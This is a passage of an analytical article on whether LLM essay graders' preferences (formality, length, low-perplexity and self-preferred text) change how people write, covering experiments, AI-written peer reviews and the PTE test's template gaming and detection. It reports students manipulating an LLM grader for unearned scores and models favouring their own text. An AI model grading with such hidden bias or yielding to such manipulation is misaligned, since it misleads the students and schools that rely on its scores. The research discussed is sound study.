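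The figures on length come closer to measuring an incentive. On the American essays, length correlated with score at 0.71 for human scorers and 0.47 for the model, so if anything, students had more reason to pad their essays for the humans. In the learner dataset with the low grammar scores, the correlation was higher for the model, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for human scorers. LLM graders don't seem to share e-rater's dependence on length in every case.

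Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting these biases with a small sample of essays that people have scored. If the model's grammar scores average 1.04 points too low in the sample, a school can add 1.04 to every student's grammar score. The researchers could usually detect the bias in grammar and conventions with five essays. To detect the bias in overall scores on the American essays, they needed 515 essays in one part of the dataset and 1,460 in the other, because the bias was tiny compared with the variation between essays. Five essays may be enough to notice a large bias, but they are too few to measure it precisely.

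Adding a constant to every score makes the grades fairer on average but doesn't change the incentive to write formally. Suppose an LLM grader gives the formal version of an argument 7 and the informal version 5.1. If the school adds a point to every score, they get 8 and 6.1, so the formal version still scores 1.9 points higher. To remove that difference, the school would need human scores for enough formal and informal essays to correct each kind separately. It would also have to suspect that the grader favors formality, since it can't correct for a preference that nobody has thought to check.

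### Do models favor model-written text?

Formality is a fairly ordinary thing to reward. The loop would be stronger if LLM graders rewarded resemblance to their own prose. The main proposed explanation for such self-preference involves perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gave the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N as it read along, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

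Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave every word a 1 in 20 chance, the text has a perplexity of 20, and more predictable text has a lower perplexity. Models write by choosing likely words, so their own text is predictable to them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) summarizes research by Wataoka and colleagues showing that models used as judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. If this is right, models prefer their own text because it is familiar, and a student who never uses AI could get a higher grade by writing more predictably.

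Żatuchin reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. For products, each model chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 percent of the time. The models showed no clear extra preference for their own text, with an estimated effect of 1.9 percentage points and a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would probably have detected an effect of four or five points, so any preference for their own text was far smaller than their shared preference for GPT-4's descriptions.

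If the preference for model-like prose extends to essays, it could persist when a school switches to a new grading model, even if students had to work out some new preferences too. Students in districts with competing products would then be under similar pressure to write like a model. However, the experiment used old models and product descriptions, which are sales copy and very different from schoolwork.

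The evidence from education is thinner. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites research in which LLM essay scorers rated GPT-written text above human writing. This proves little on its own, because the GPT-written text may have been better. Experienced GRE raters thought quite well of GPT-4o's essays.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares models' and human experts' ratings of the same feedback on students' work. Models scored the feedback they had written higher than the experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. A grader that was generous or harsh across the board would not produce both results. These results are for feedback, though, not student essays.

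An LLM grader can also be strict with model-written text, at least in a subject where facts probably count for more than style. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on 43 essay questions like those in the CFA exam for investment professionals. An LLM grader scored the answers 5.6 points lower on average than a certified human grader did. But the comparison included no human-written answers, and the LLM grader might have been even stricter with those.

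None of these studies directly tested for self-preference in the grading of ordinary student essays. A direct test would take essays that people had scored equally and check whether an LLM grader gave higher scores to the ones that were more predictable to it. Self-preference is plausible in this setting, but most of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of text.

Some of that borrowed evidence comes from hiring, where people have more at stake than a class grade. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models used as evaluators preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, even after controlling for the quality of the content. Larger models showed a stronger preference. Comparing a model's own text with human text can't separate self-preference from the shared taste that Żatuchin found, but either way, an applicant would benefit from having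 a model write her résumé. The grader's reward would then change prose through AI-assisted writing, even if nobody learned to write differently.

### AI-written peer reviews

Reviewers also use AI to judge research, sometimes against the rules. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, prohibited reviewers from using AI to write their reviews for its 2026 meeting, but a detection tool classified 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one AI-written and one human-written review. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human-written ones. The study's abstract describes this 0.30-point difference as a full point.

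The reviews also differed in what they discussed. Human reviewers were 32 percent more likely to mention clarity as a strength, 58 percent more likely to mention it as a weakness, and 32 percent more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI-written reviews were 136 percent more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84 percent more likely to mention scalability.

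Pairing the reviews this way rules out the possibility that the AI-written reviews were of better papers, but not that the reviewers themselves differed. People who have a chatbot write their reviews may be more lenient anyway, and some may have chosen the score themselves and used the chatbot only for the text. The researchers also relied on software to identify the AI-written reviews and on another model to label what each review discussed.

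These results suggest that AI graders don't reward polish in every task. A researcher writing for AI reviewers would add details on how to repeat her experiments and might spend less time making the paper clear, because these reviewers reward what a paper contains more than how its sentences sound. Any consistent preferences AI judges have may depend a lot on the task, and the same may be true of the AI judges that produce preference data.

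### What high agreement can hide

The best case for AI judges comes from Comparative Judgement, in which they pick the better of two pieces instead of giving marks. Choosing between pieces solves the problem of overall harshness, because even a harsh judge has to pick one. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* describes how the company combines thousands of these choices into a scale, which it then checks against human choices.

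On creative writing, Christodoulou and Wheadon report that the AI judges agree with human judges 82 to 83 percent of the time, while two human judges agree with each other about 85 percent. The AI scores also rise with pupils' age as earlier research on children's writing would predict. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well in both groups. Christodoulou has read the largest disagreements and thinks most were human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. She has also tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark and hasn't found one that would work.

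They run the company, so they have an interest in good results, but this is substantial evidence that the AI judges value much of what people value. The AI disagrees with a person in about 17 or 18 of 100 comparisons, while a second person disagrees in 15. The agreement rate would be the same whether the AI's disagreements were random or it picked the tidier piece in most of them. Pupils can't learn anything from random disagreements, but they can learn to be tidy if the AI tends to favour tidier writing.

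An LLM grader can have a high QWK and still be consistently biased against a style of writing. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of one point, and one essay in ten is informal, regardless of quality. The grader matches the human score on every essay except the informal ones, which it scores one point lower. The average squared difference between the grader's scores and the human scores is 0.1, and random pairing would give about 2.1, so QWK is 1 − 0.1/2.1, or about 0.95. Almost any testing program would accept that, even though every informal writer could gain a point by writing formally.

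If they all switched to formal writing, and people gave the formal versions the same scores as the informal ones, agreement would rise from 0.95 to 1 because the informal writing had disappeared. Agreement would fall if students instead learned tricks that raised the AI's scores but not people's.

No More Marking guards against such tricks by having people make 10 percent of its judgements, enough for a human to see every piece of writing twice. It cites researchers who, in 2001, fooled an earlier scoring program by repeating one paragraph 37 times. If pupils started getting high marks for empty prose, the human judges would probably notice. They would be much less likely to notice if pupils stopped writing in a style that people accepted but the AI marked down, because people and the AI would not disagree about the new essays.

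## Do people write differently when a machine will judge them?

A grader's preferences can change prose only if writers respond to them, which is the second link of the loop. Researchers can seldom tell from state tests how students would have written under different scoring, because a state usually changes its scoring for everyone at once. They can test this in an experiment by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning them to expect a person or a machine to judge their writing. A few researchers have done this since 2020, mostly with online workers and job applicants.

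### Captions for a person or for ChatGPT

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to describe 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters (roughly 25 to 70 words), and the researchers asked for interesting, effortful and accurate captions. They told 103 randomly chosen people that a graduate student would judge their captions, and the other 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other, and a reminder of who the judge was stayed on the screen throughout.

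Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture. Captions competed only with others written for the same evaluator, so writers had no financial reason to try less hard if they expected a lenient one. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each scored all the captions out of 9, regardless of which evaluator the writer had expected.

| | Wrote for a person | Wrote for ChatGPT |
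|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average score from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average score from people | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who wrote for ChatGPT produced more text in less time than people who wrote for somebody else, but ChatGPT gave them lower scores.

Human graders scored the ChatGPT group 0.10 points higher, but only because the group wrote more. They gave about one more point for every 100 extra characters, so the group's extra 22 characters added about 0.22 points. At equal length, the group would have scored about 0.12 points lower. ChatGPT gave half as much credit for length. It scored the group 0.27 points lower, and adjusting for length widens that gap to about 0.38.

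These adjusted figures are less reliable than the raw ones because the choice of evaluator affected caption length. A 250-character caption was long for someone writing for a person but ordinary for someone writing for ChatGPT, so captions of that length may have come from different kinds of writers in the two groups. The most reliable results are more text, less time and lower scores from ChatGPT, which need no adjustment.

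The researchers treated pasting as the main sign that someone had used outside help, such as a chatbot. It was 9.7 percentage points more common in the ChatGPT group, so washback and AI-assisted writing may overlap here, with the grader leading people to use a chatbot. Pasting explains the difference in time but not all of the difference in length, since captions without pasted text were also longer in the ChatGPT group.

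The doubling in pasting also depends on a few people. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and wrote over 70 percent of all captions with pasted text. A slightly different random split of those 26 could have changed the gap a lot.

People may use AI less when they expect a human to evaluate their work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI because they expected a human manager to mark them down for it, and they marked others down for using AI when they were the evaluators. If students feel this way about their teachers, an AI grader could increase AI-assisted writing by removing a reader whose opinion they care about. The caption writers cared somewhat more about a person's opinion than ChatGPT's. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their happiness with a high score as 4.41 if it came from a person and 4.09 if it came from ChatGPT.

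### Describing yourself to an algorithm

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, with twelve studies and 13,342 participants. It found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect AI to assess them, which it calls the AI assessment effect.

Their pilot used real applications for an event-planning job on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The researchers posted two advertisements for the job, one mentioning an AI assessor and the other a human one. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 when told of an AI assessor and 4.02 when told of a human one. The assignment wasn't properly random, since the researchers alternated batches of invitations and freelancers decided whether to apply. The researchers also asked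 applicants to describe themselves so as to convince the assessor, which gave them a reason to guess what the assessor likes.

Study 1 asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college, where either an AI or a person, assigned at random, would assess how they approached an unspecified task. On seven-point scales, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 vs. 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 vs. 4.82) than the other group did. Both differences were a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

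The two groups differed much more in their beliefs about the assessor. People rated the AI 5.79 and the human 4.19 on whether the assessor would value analytical traits over intuitive ones. In the researchers' mediation analysis, this belief accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point rise in analytical self-ratings. The analysis can't establish that the belief caused the rise, because both measures came from the same survey. But later studies in the series changed the belief directly.

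In Study 3, 1,138 people rated themselves twice, at least four days apart. In the first round, the average analytical rating was 5.42 among people with no assessor, 5.60 among those facing a human, and 5.85 among those facing an AI. Both kinds of assessor made people claim to be more analytical, but the AI had more than twice the effect of the human. People who faced both rated themselves 6.00 on average for the AI and 5.52 for the human, and those who faced the AI first lowered their ratings when a human took over.

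Study 3 of the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) suggests that people change how they present themselves to suit an assessor, then drop the change within days when they face a different one. That is less permanent than Emanuel de Bellis implies when he says in the paper, "We become what we believe AI wants to see." For AI grading to change the training data of later models, the new habits would have to persist when nobody is grading.

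The effect extended beyond rating scales to a task with something at stake. In Study 4, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and their answers determined whether they could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 16 for people facing an algorithm and 18 for people facing a person, a small shift toward the analytical attributes.

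### From captions to essays

A caption is too short for a thesis or a personal story, and a self-rating contains no prose. People who claim to be analytical when an algorithm will judge them might still write the same essay as before.

The closest test with schoolwork found no difference in writing style. In *Undergraduates’ Writing Styles Do Not Vary By Perceived Human or AI Grader* (Governale, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 110 undergraduates completed a short assessment modeled on the essay in the ACT, an American college admissions exam. Coders compared ideas, development, organization and language between students who thought an AI would grade them and students who expected a person. If the groups were equal in size, a study this small would detect an effect as big as the one on caption length, 0.28 standard deviations, only about three times in ten. The result is therefore evidence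 against a large immediate change in essays, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

People don't always produce more for a machine, so it would be too broad to conclude from the captions that people write more for AI. In *Is anybody listening?* (Langer, König and Hemsing, 2020), 124 people, mostly German students, recorded spoken answers in a mock job interview. Those who expected automatic evaluation gave shorter answers, reported less deceptive impression management, such as exaggerating to look good, and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform. The results may differ from the captions because people in 2020 imagined cruder software than ChatGPT, or because talking to a machine is more awkward than typing for one.

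All of these experiments were also brief. They measured how people responded when told who would judge them, whereas an LLM might grade a student's work for years. The effect could fade as the novelty wears off, or grow as the student learns what the grader rewards.

### Writing for an imagined grader

The caption writers got no scores as they worked, because each caption's rank depended on what everyone else wrote, so they had to guess what the grader would reward. They wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for human graders. Almog and colleagues suspect that people writing for a human kept their captions short because they thought a human would prefer concise ones. But the human graders rewarded length twice as strongly as ChatGPT did.

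The later studies by Goergen and colleagues show that such guesses matter, because the studies changed only people's beliefs about the algorithm. All used the ranking task, where a higher total means a less analytical self-presentation. In Study 5a, some participants first wrote down reasons why the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. Their median total was 20, the same as for people facing a human, compared with 18 for people facing the algorithm without this exercise.

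Study 5b went further by telling participants that it was a misjudgment to think algorithms can't process emotions and intuition, and asking them for a reason why this algorithm might focus on those qualities. The median rose to 21, compared with 20 for a human assessor and 19 for an algorithm with no such instructions, so people now presented themselves as *less* analytical for the algorithm than for a person. A couple of sentences about the grader were enough to reverse the adaptation, though the size of the reversal doesn't mean much because the instructions hinted heavily at what to emphasize.

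The effect was weaker for participants in Study 6 who learned that AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision. Their median was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Having teachers check an LLM grader's scores might therefore reduce this kind of adaptation without ending it.

A simple model makes the consequence for the loop clearer. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), a person who knows how an algorithm scores her changes each feature of her behavior by the weight the algorithm puts on it, divided by how costly the feature is to change. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study what happens when people respond to the weights they perceive instead of the real ones. Putting the two together, if aₖ is the real weight on feature k, bₖ is the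 weight the writer believes in, and cₖ is the cost of changing it, then

change in feature k = bₖ / cₖ

change in score = the sum of aₖ × bₖ / cₖ over all features

Suppose Ruth's grader gives one point for each unit of formality and one for each unit of concrete detail, and the difficulty of changing either is 1. Ruth is right about formality, but she is convinced that software can't appreciate a story, so she believes each unit of detail loses her two points. She adds one unit of formality and cuts two units of detail, which changes her score by 1 − 2 = −1. This is washback, because the AI grader changed her writing, but overall the change moved her away from what the grader rewards.

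If a student's classmates share her belief about what AI graders value, their essays may all change in the same direction, towards what people commonly think AI prefers. The feedback loop, however, requires the model's actual preferences to influence the writing. The two will sometimes coincide. Someone who expects AI to value analysis may write more formally, and some LLM graders do reward formality. A student's writing could then move closer to the model's preferences without her having learned anything about them.

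Knowing the real criteria helps people adapt to an algorithm, though less than one might expect. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* includes a field experiment in Kenya with an app that imitated those used to decide on small digital loans. Participants earned money if the app predicted that they had a high income. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), participants who could see the algorithm's weights tended to change their behavior in the right direction, though their responses varied a lot, while those who couldn't see the weights often didn't get the direction right.

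Ebrahimi and colleagues made the task even easier by showing 100 people a bar chart of how much each part of a college application actually counted, then asking them to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts. When the parts counted about equally, 35 of 52 people found the best division, but only 6 of 48 did when some parts counted much more than others. In the hardest version, people gave the most important part about four hours when it deserved eight. Students who have read a grader's rubric might similarly spread their effort over everything in it, including the parts that barely matter.

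People learn more about what a machine rewards when it scores them repeatedly. In 2020 a boy in the United States got 50 out of 100, within seconds, for his first short history answer on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, worked out by trial and error that the software looked for keywords. According to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, he then got full marks by writing two sentences followed by a list of likely keywords.

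An LLM grader is harder to work out, but students may be able to get high scores without understanding it. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a course at National Taiwan University with 1,028 students. The students could read the grader's instructions, run an assignment through it about 80 times, and hand in whichever score they liked best. Forty-seven percent tried to manipulate it into giving a high score regardless of the work. They were adapting to the actual grader, but this is limited support for the loop, since a student who has found such a trick doesn't need to change her style.

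Real classrooms probably fall somewhere between the caption experiment and the Taiwanese course, depending on how often students get a score and whether they can resubmit.

### Warning writers about AI detection

AI-detection software penalizes text that looks model-written, so people whose writing will be checked by it have a reason to move away from model-preferred style.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether warning people about AI detection software changes what they write. Twenty-one people each wrote opinion pieces of 200 to 400 words for and against remote work, with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyze their text and that the study would record the score, and the other nine saw no notice. The notice threatened no penalty. Tabach assigned people to the two groups alternately as they signed up, not at random.

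The warned writers spent a median of 668 seconds on each piece, compared with 560 for the others. Most still submitted something close to the chatbot's text. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of one of its responses, the median was 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the others. Tabach found no clear difference between the groups in sentence length, vocabulary, contractions or use of the first person.

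Then 251 judges read pairs of pieces, one from each group, and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13 percent of 1,999 comparisons. By Tabach's test, the odds of this happening by chance are well below one in a thousand, but the test treats every comparison as independent even though the same 41 pieces were reused. One warned writer also never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two pieces about three quarters of the time. Without those two pieces, the figure falls to 52.1 percent, which would not be significant at the 5 percent level even by the same lenient test. The warning may have persuaded a few people to do their own writing, but the experiment gives little evidence that it changed style more generally.

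Students who face real penalties may try harder. The University of Warwick reports that "delve" and similar words rose sharply in student reports until 2024 and then plummeted in 2025, perhaps because students didn't want to sound like AI. Newer chatbots may also have used those words less. If students are avoiding the words, they are again adapting to what they believe about a reader, but they could still keep the rest of a chatbot's style. For example, a student whose work goes through both an LLM grader and an AI detector might delete only the words known as signs of AI and keep the signposted paragraphs that score well.

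### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned students to human or AI grading over a series of essays and then looked at how they write on their own, but several experiments come close. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) randomly assigned 354 economics students to feedback from teaching assistants who either did or didn't see AI suggestions, but it measured revisions of the same drafts, not later writing. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) varied whether students could use AI for an essay, but both people and a model graded everyone's work. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the similarity of AI-assisted texts depended on whether writers earned money for originality or for technical quality, so comparisons of graders should hold the criteria fixed.

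In a suitable experiment, every class would write the same eight essays over a school year, under the same rubric. Trained people would score half the classes and an LLM would score the rest, with both sets of scores adjusted to the same average and spread so that neither grader seemed harsher. In each half, the researchers would tell only some classes who was grading. Students in the other classes could learn only from their scores, so if those graded by the LLM wrote differently from those graded by people, that would show adaptation to what the graders reward. If the difference were larger or in a different direction in the informed classes, beliefs about AI would be the likely reason.

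At the end of the year, and again six months later, all the students would write an ungraded essay by hand under supervision. This would exclude AI assistance and show whether any habit had lasted. Students would still read AI prose elsewhere, but random assignment should spread that exposure evenly between the groups. Before the study, the researchers would need to choose which features to measure by checking which changes in style raise the LLM's scores when the content stays the same. They would also need to measure how much students differ from one another, as well as the averages.

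The experiment would need about 400 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, if students were assigned individually. But classmates compare grades, so it makes more sense to assign whole classes. That requires more students, because classmates tend to write alike. If differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in writing and each class has 25 students, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, to more than 1,300 per group. Comparing the graders among uninformed students alone would take over 100 classes, and adding the informed classes would at least double that. A large school district that already plans to buy an LLM grader could run most of this experiment by introducing the grader in a random half of its classes a year before the rest.

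## What happened in an English test scored by machine since 2009?

Without that experiment, the next best evidence comes from the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE), a computer-based exam that people take to prove their English to universities and immigration authorities. It started in 2009, and for most of its history software has scored nearly all of the answers. *Test Taker Perspectives*, a survey of 663 candidates by Pearson's Ellen Barrow, found that the most common reasons for taking it were study (36 percent) and permanent residency or settlement (34 percent). Somebody who needs a score to stay in Australia has far more reason to work out what the software rewards than an online worker captioning photographs for a $1 bonus.

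The PTE provides evidence on the second link of the loop. Its machine scoring began long before ChatGPT, so it can show whether people adapt to machine scoring, but not whether they drift towards a chatbot's style.

Most of the evidence comes from Pearson, which sells the test and so has an interest in presenting the problem as under control and blaming the coaching industry for it. But Pearson has data that nobody else has, and some of what it reports is unflattering.

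### How a memorized template works

The PTE essay is an argument of 200 to 300 words. A candidate could memorize a whole essay that is known to score well, but it would help only if the right question came up, and the test draws on a large pool of questions. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, describe the way around this, which is to memorize a fixed text with gaps for the topic. A short invented example:

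> The question of whether ___ benefits society has provoked considerable controversy. Although its detractors raise legitimate concerns, I firmly maintain that the advantages of ___ substantially outweigh its drawbacks. Furthermore, history demonstrates that communities which embrace ___ tend to prosper.

A candidate asked whether cities should spend more on public transport writes "public transport" in all three gaps. If the question is about homework, she writes "homework" instead, and the text then claims that communities which embrace homework tend to prosper. The transport version has 43 words, and the only six she chose came from the question.

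Real templates are longer and often stranger. A Pearson white paper, *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), quotes one that begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology".

A template like this supplies the rare words, connectives, varied sentences and correct grammar that a scoring engine can wrongly score as skill. It also gives a weak writer very few chances to make mistakes. Nonsense essays exploit the same weakness in the engine, but a filled-in template more or less makes sense.

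The PTE has always had some protection against irrelevant answers. A set of rules that Pearson calls the content gatekeeper gives zero to an answer that is completely off topic, unintelligible, the wrong length or not in English. According to Hughes and Clesham, the gatekeeper caught basic templates, but later ones were harder to spot, for human raters too, because they could look relevant to almost any question.

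### Speaking the way the software supposedly likes

Candidates also memorize templates for the speaking tasks. In one task, they look at a picture or chart for 25 seconds and then describe it for 40. In a template that Hughes and Clesham reproduce, the speaker calls the picture beautiful, names three colors and three numbers, and concludes that the picture is very informative. Some candidates choose the colors and numbers before they see the picture. According to the white paper, such answers don't score especially well.

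Other candidates changed how they spoke because of what they believed about the software. Coaches told some to repeat only part of a sentence they had heard, because every extra word was another chance to make an error. Others learned to fill all the available time by repeating phrases or adding irrelevant material. Some spoke like robots, talked unnaturally fast or imitated a British accent because they had heard that the scoring system gave higher marks for it. Hughes and Clesham say these people did not intend to cheat and were following bad advice based on "incorrect assumptions about the automated scoring system".

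Test takers prepared according to what they believed about the machine, which is a form of washback (the effect of a test on teaching and learning). Beliefs about an algorithm also changed behavior in the experiments where people presented themselves as more analytical, but the test takers spent money and months of preparation acting on theirs.

The assumptions may not all have been incorrect. Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, interviewed 60 people who had recently taken the PTE more than once. They changed their preparation depending on their previous results. Significant improvements were most common in speaking, but some of their speaking strategies had nothing to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. Zou, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation of the New Version*,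 add that many of these repeat candidates worked on their fluency and pronunciation, often because coaches or high-scoring friends had told them that faster speech could raise their scores. Some practiced by talking to Google's voice recognition.

Zou and colleagues interviewed ten Chinese candidates, who said they raised their speaking scores by never pausing and by changing the quality of their voices. One said a person could score very high in speaking without being a strong speaker. Another struggled with pronunciation and eventually switched to Duolingo's English test.

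None of this proves that the tricks worked, because people who retake a test have had more practice, and those who had an unlucky day the first time tend to improve anyway. But if the software counts pauses as a sign of poor fluency, a candidate who never pauses should score somewhat higher. Pearson's *What strategies improve English test performance* advises candidates to "make your English easy to evaluate" and links this advice to automated scoring. Pearson funded both interview studies, which makes their less flattering findings somewhat more credible.

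### How Pearson detects templates

Pearson's template detector is called AuDITR. The descriptions by Samant and colleagues and by Hughes and Clesham fit together roughly as follows.

1. Pearson builds a list of known templates from coaching websites and from software that searches candidates' answers for repeated text. Researchers check that the list doesn't include phrases any essay might use, such as "in conclusion". They also cut the templates into smaller pieces, since candidates mix parts of different ones.
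2. The detector moves a window of several consecutive words along the essay and compares each stretch with the template pieces and the question. It measures how many edits would turn one string into the other, so changing a word or two may not be enough to avoid a match.
3. It counts the words that match neither a template nor the question, which Pearson calls authentic. It also counts the words outside the templates and the words outside the question, and expresses all three counts as percentages of the essay.
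4. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turns these six figures into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the detector classifies the essay as heavily templated.

The invented transport paragraph has 37 words from the template, six from the question and no authentic ones. Suppose the candidate adds, "My brother takes the bus to the hospital where he works nights. When the route closed for a month, he slept in his car." The paragraph now has 24 authentic words out of 67, or 36 percent. These sentences might add little to her score from an engine that rewards rare words and connectives, but they could keep her essay from being classified as a template.

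Samant and colleagues used a list of templates instead of the more usual approach of training a language model to recognize templated essays. Such a model could learn the particular phrases in its training essays and miss new ones. With AuDITR, Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining.

The published test of the detector is small. Experts labeled 319 essays, 213 for training and 106 for testing, and considered 55 of the test essays heavily templated. AuDITR flagged 32 essays, all among those 55, so its precision, the share of flagged essays that the experts also considered heavily templated, was 100 percent. Its recall, the share of heavily templated essays that it flagged, was 32/55, or 58.2 percent. Some of the 23 it missed used templates that weren't on the list, and the experts had judged others more strictly than the detector did.

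Pearson chose to let the detector miss many of the essays it was meant to catch, to avoid punishing honest candidates. But the test set contained only 51 essays that the detector could have flagged wrongly. A detector that wrongly flags one in twenty such essays would still have about a 7 percent chance of making no mistakes on 51 of them.

Hughes and Clesham report a larger check on 2,000 randomly selected essays. Two human raters agreed on 1,530 of them, and among those the detector flagged 16 that neither rater had flagged. Pearson reviewed the 16, found a lot of known template text in every one, and concluded that there were no real false positives. This could well be right, because a rater who has never seen a template can easily miss it. But the calculation leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, where a wrong decision is probably most likely.

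People find templates hard to spot. Samant and colleagues say that raters often give a candidate the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognize it only after reading nearly the same words several times. In another set of 4,000 essays, two readings agreed only 77 percent of the time on whether an essay contained any templating. Software that can compare thousands of essays has an advantage, because the best evidence of a template is similar wording in other people's essays.

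### New templates after every update

Pearson added automated template detection to the live test in 2022 and gave a zero to any answer above the threshold. After the first release, the detection rate fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates. They looked at recent answers and social media and found that candidates had switched to new ones. Influencers and forum users were discussing how the "algorithm had changed".

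Pearson updated its list and developed ways to find new templates automatically. Detection jumped with each release, then declined over the following months as new templates spread. Samant and colleagues compare this to spam filtering, where each new filter leads spammers to find a way around it. They removed the percentages and dates from their graph to protect company information, so the graph doesn't show how much detection fell.

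Even without the numbers, this is better evidence of adaptation to a machine than the one-off experiments provide, because candidates changed their behavior after the scoring changed, and this happened several times. The candidates also had help that the caption writers lacked, since a coach with many students can compare their scores and tell the next group what seems to work. But much of the adaptation replaced one set of stock phrases with another, and the essays may not have become better or worse.

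The detector's effect on incentives depends on how often people can retake the test. Suppose an honest essay would earn a candidate 8 points and a templated one 11, or zero if the detector catches it. With a 58.2 percent chance of detection, the templated essay earns 4.6 points on average, so she does better writing honestly. But if she needs only one good result and can afford to take the test twice, she has about a 66 percent chance of getting a templated essay past the detector at least once, assuming she uses a different template each time and the chances are independent. Her chances would be higher with a brand-new template.

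According to Samant and colleagues, online coaching videos increasingly warned that a template alone wouldn't get a high score. They told candidates to write about the actual question and to fill the template's gaps with more than single words, in correct English. Pearson's researchers find this encouraging, and it does look like a move towards positive washback, since filling a gap with a good sentence takes more English than copying "public transport" three times. But the advice still assumes that people will use a template, and the researchers give no count of the videos and no evidence that candidates' own writing improved.

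### Human markers return

Pearson wanted to impose automatic penalties only where human raters would reliably agree. Raters agreed about 80 percent of the time, so the 2022 system penalized only fairly blatant cases.

In August 2024, Hughes and Clesham announced a second phase for two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. Both a person and the software would score the content of each answer. The person would also see a note from the detector showing whether it had found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the person and the software disagreed, a senior rater would decide. In a trial with 998 people, speaking scores with and without human marking had a correlation of 0.95, but the raters didn't see the detector's notes, so the trial didn't test the full system that Pearson was about to introduce.

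Pearson extended human marking to the essay on August 7, 2025. Pearson (2025) announced that people would work alongside AI to better detect copied or unoriginal answers. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* explains that software and a person now both score content in seven of the 22 question types, including the essay and written summaries. If their scores differ, a second person decides. The human markers use the same rating scales as the software and don't see the candidate's name or photograph.

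The new system should make empty essays less rewarding, but software alone still scores pronunciation and fluency, so candidates have as much reason as before to worry about how their accent and pace affect their scores. Pearson still describes the test as "primarily AI scored". It presents machine scoring of speech as a protection against human prejudice, and many candidates seem to agree. In Barrow's survey, 77 percent said that tests marked by AI are fair, reliable and trustworthy, although several of the people she interviewed wanted some human marking as well. All the participants had volunteered for a Pearson study, so they may trust the company more than most candidates do.

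### How much of this is the machine's fault?

Hughes and Clesham argue that templates are a problem for every high-stakes English test with an essay. Research on other tests mostly supports this claim, though it is also the explanation Pearson would prefer.

The clearest comparison is with IELTS, where people mark the essays. Wray and Pegg (2009), in *The effect of memorized learning on the writing scores*, analyzed 233 IELTS essays by Chinese speakers. They sorted the text into errors, words copied from the question, generic phrases worth memorizing for almost any essay, and correct English specific to the topic. Higher-scoring essays had fewer errors and more topic-specific text. The amount of generic text was about the same at every score level, except at one test center. This suggests that examiners didn't simply give higher scores for more stock phrases, and that even strong writers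 used them.

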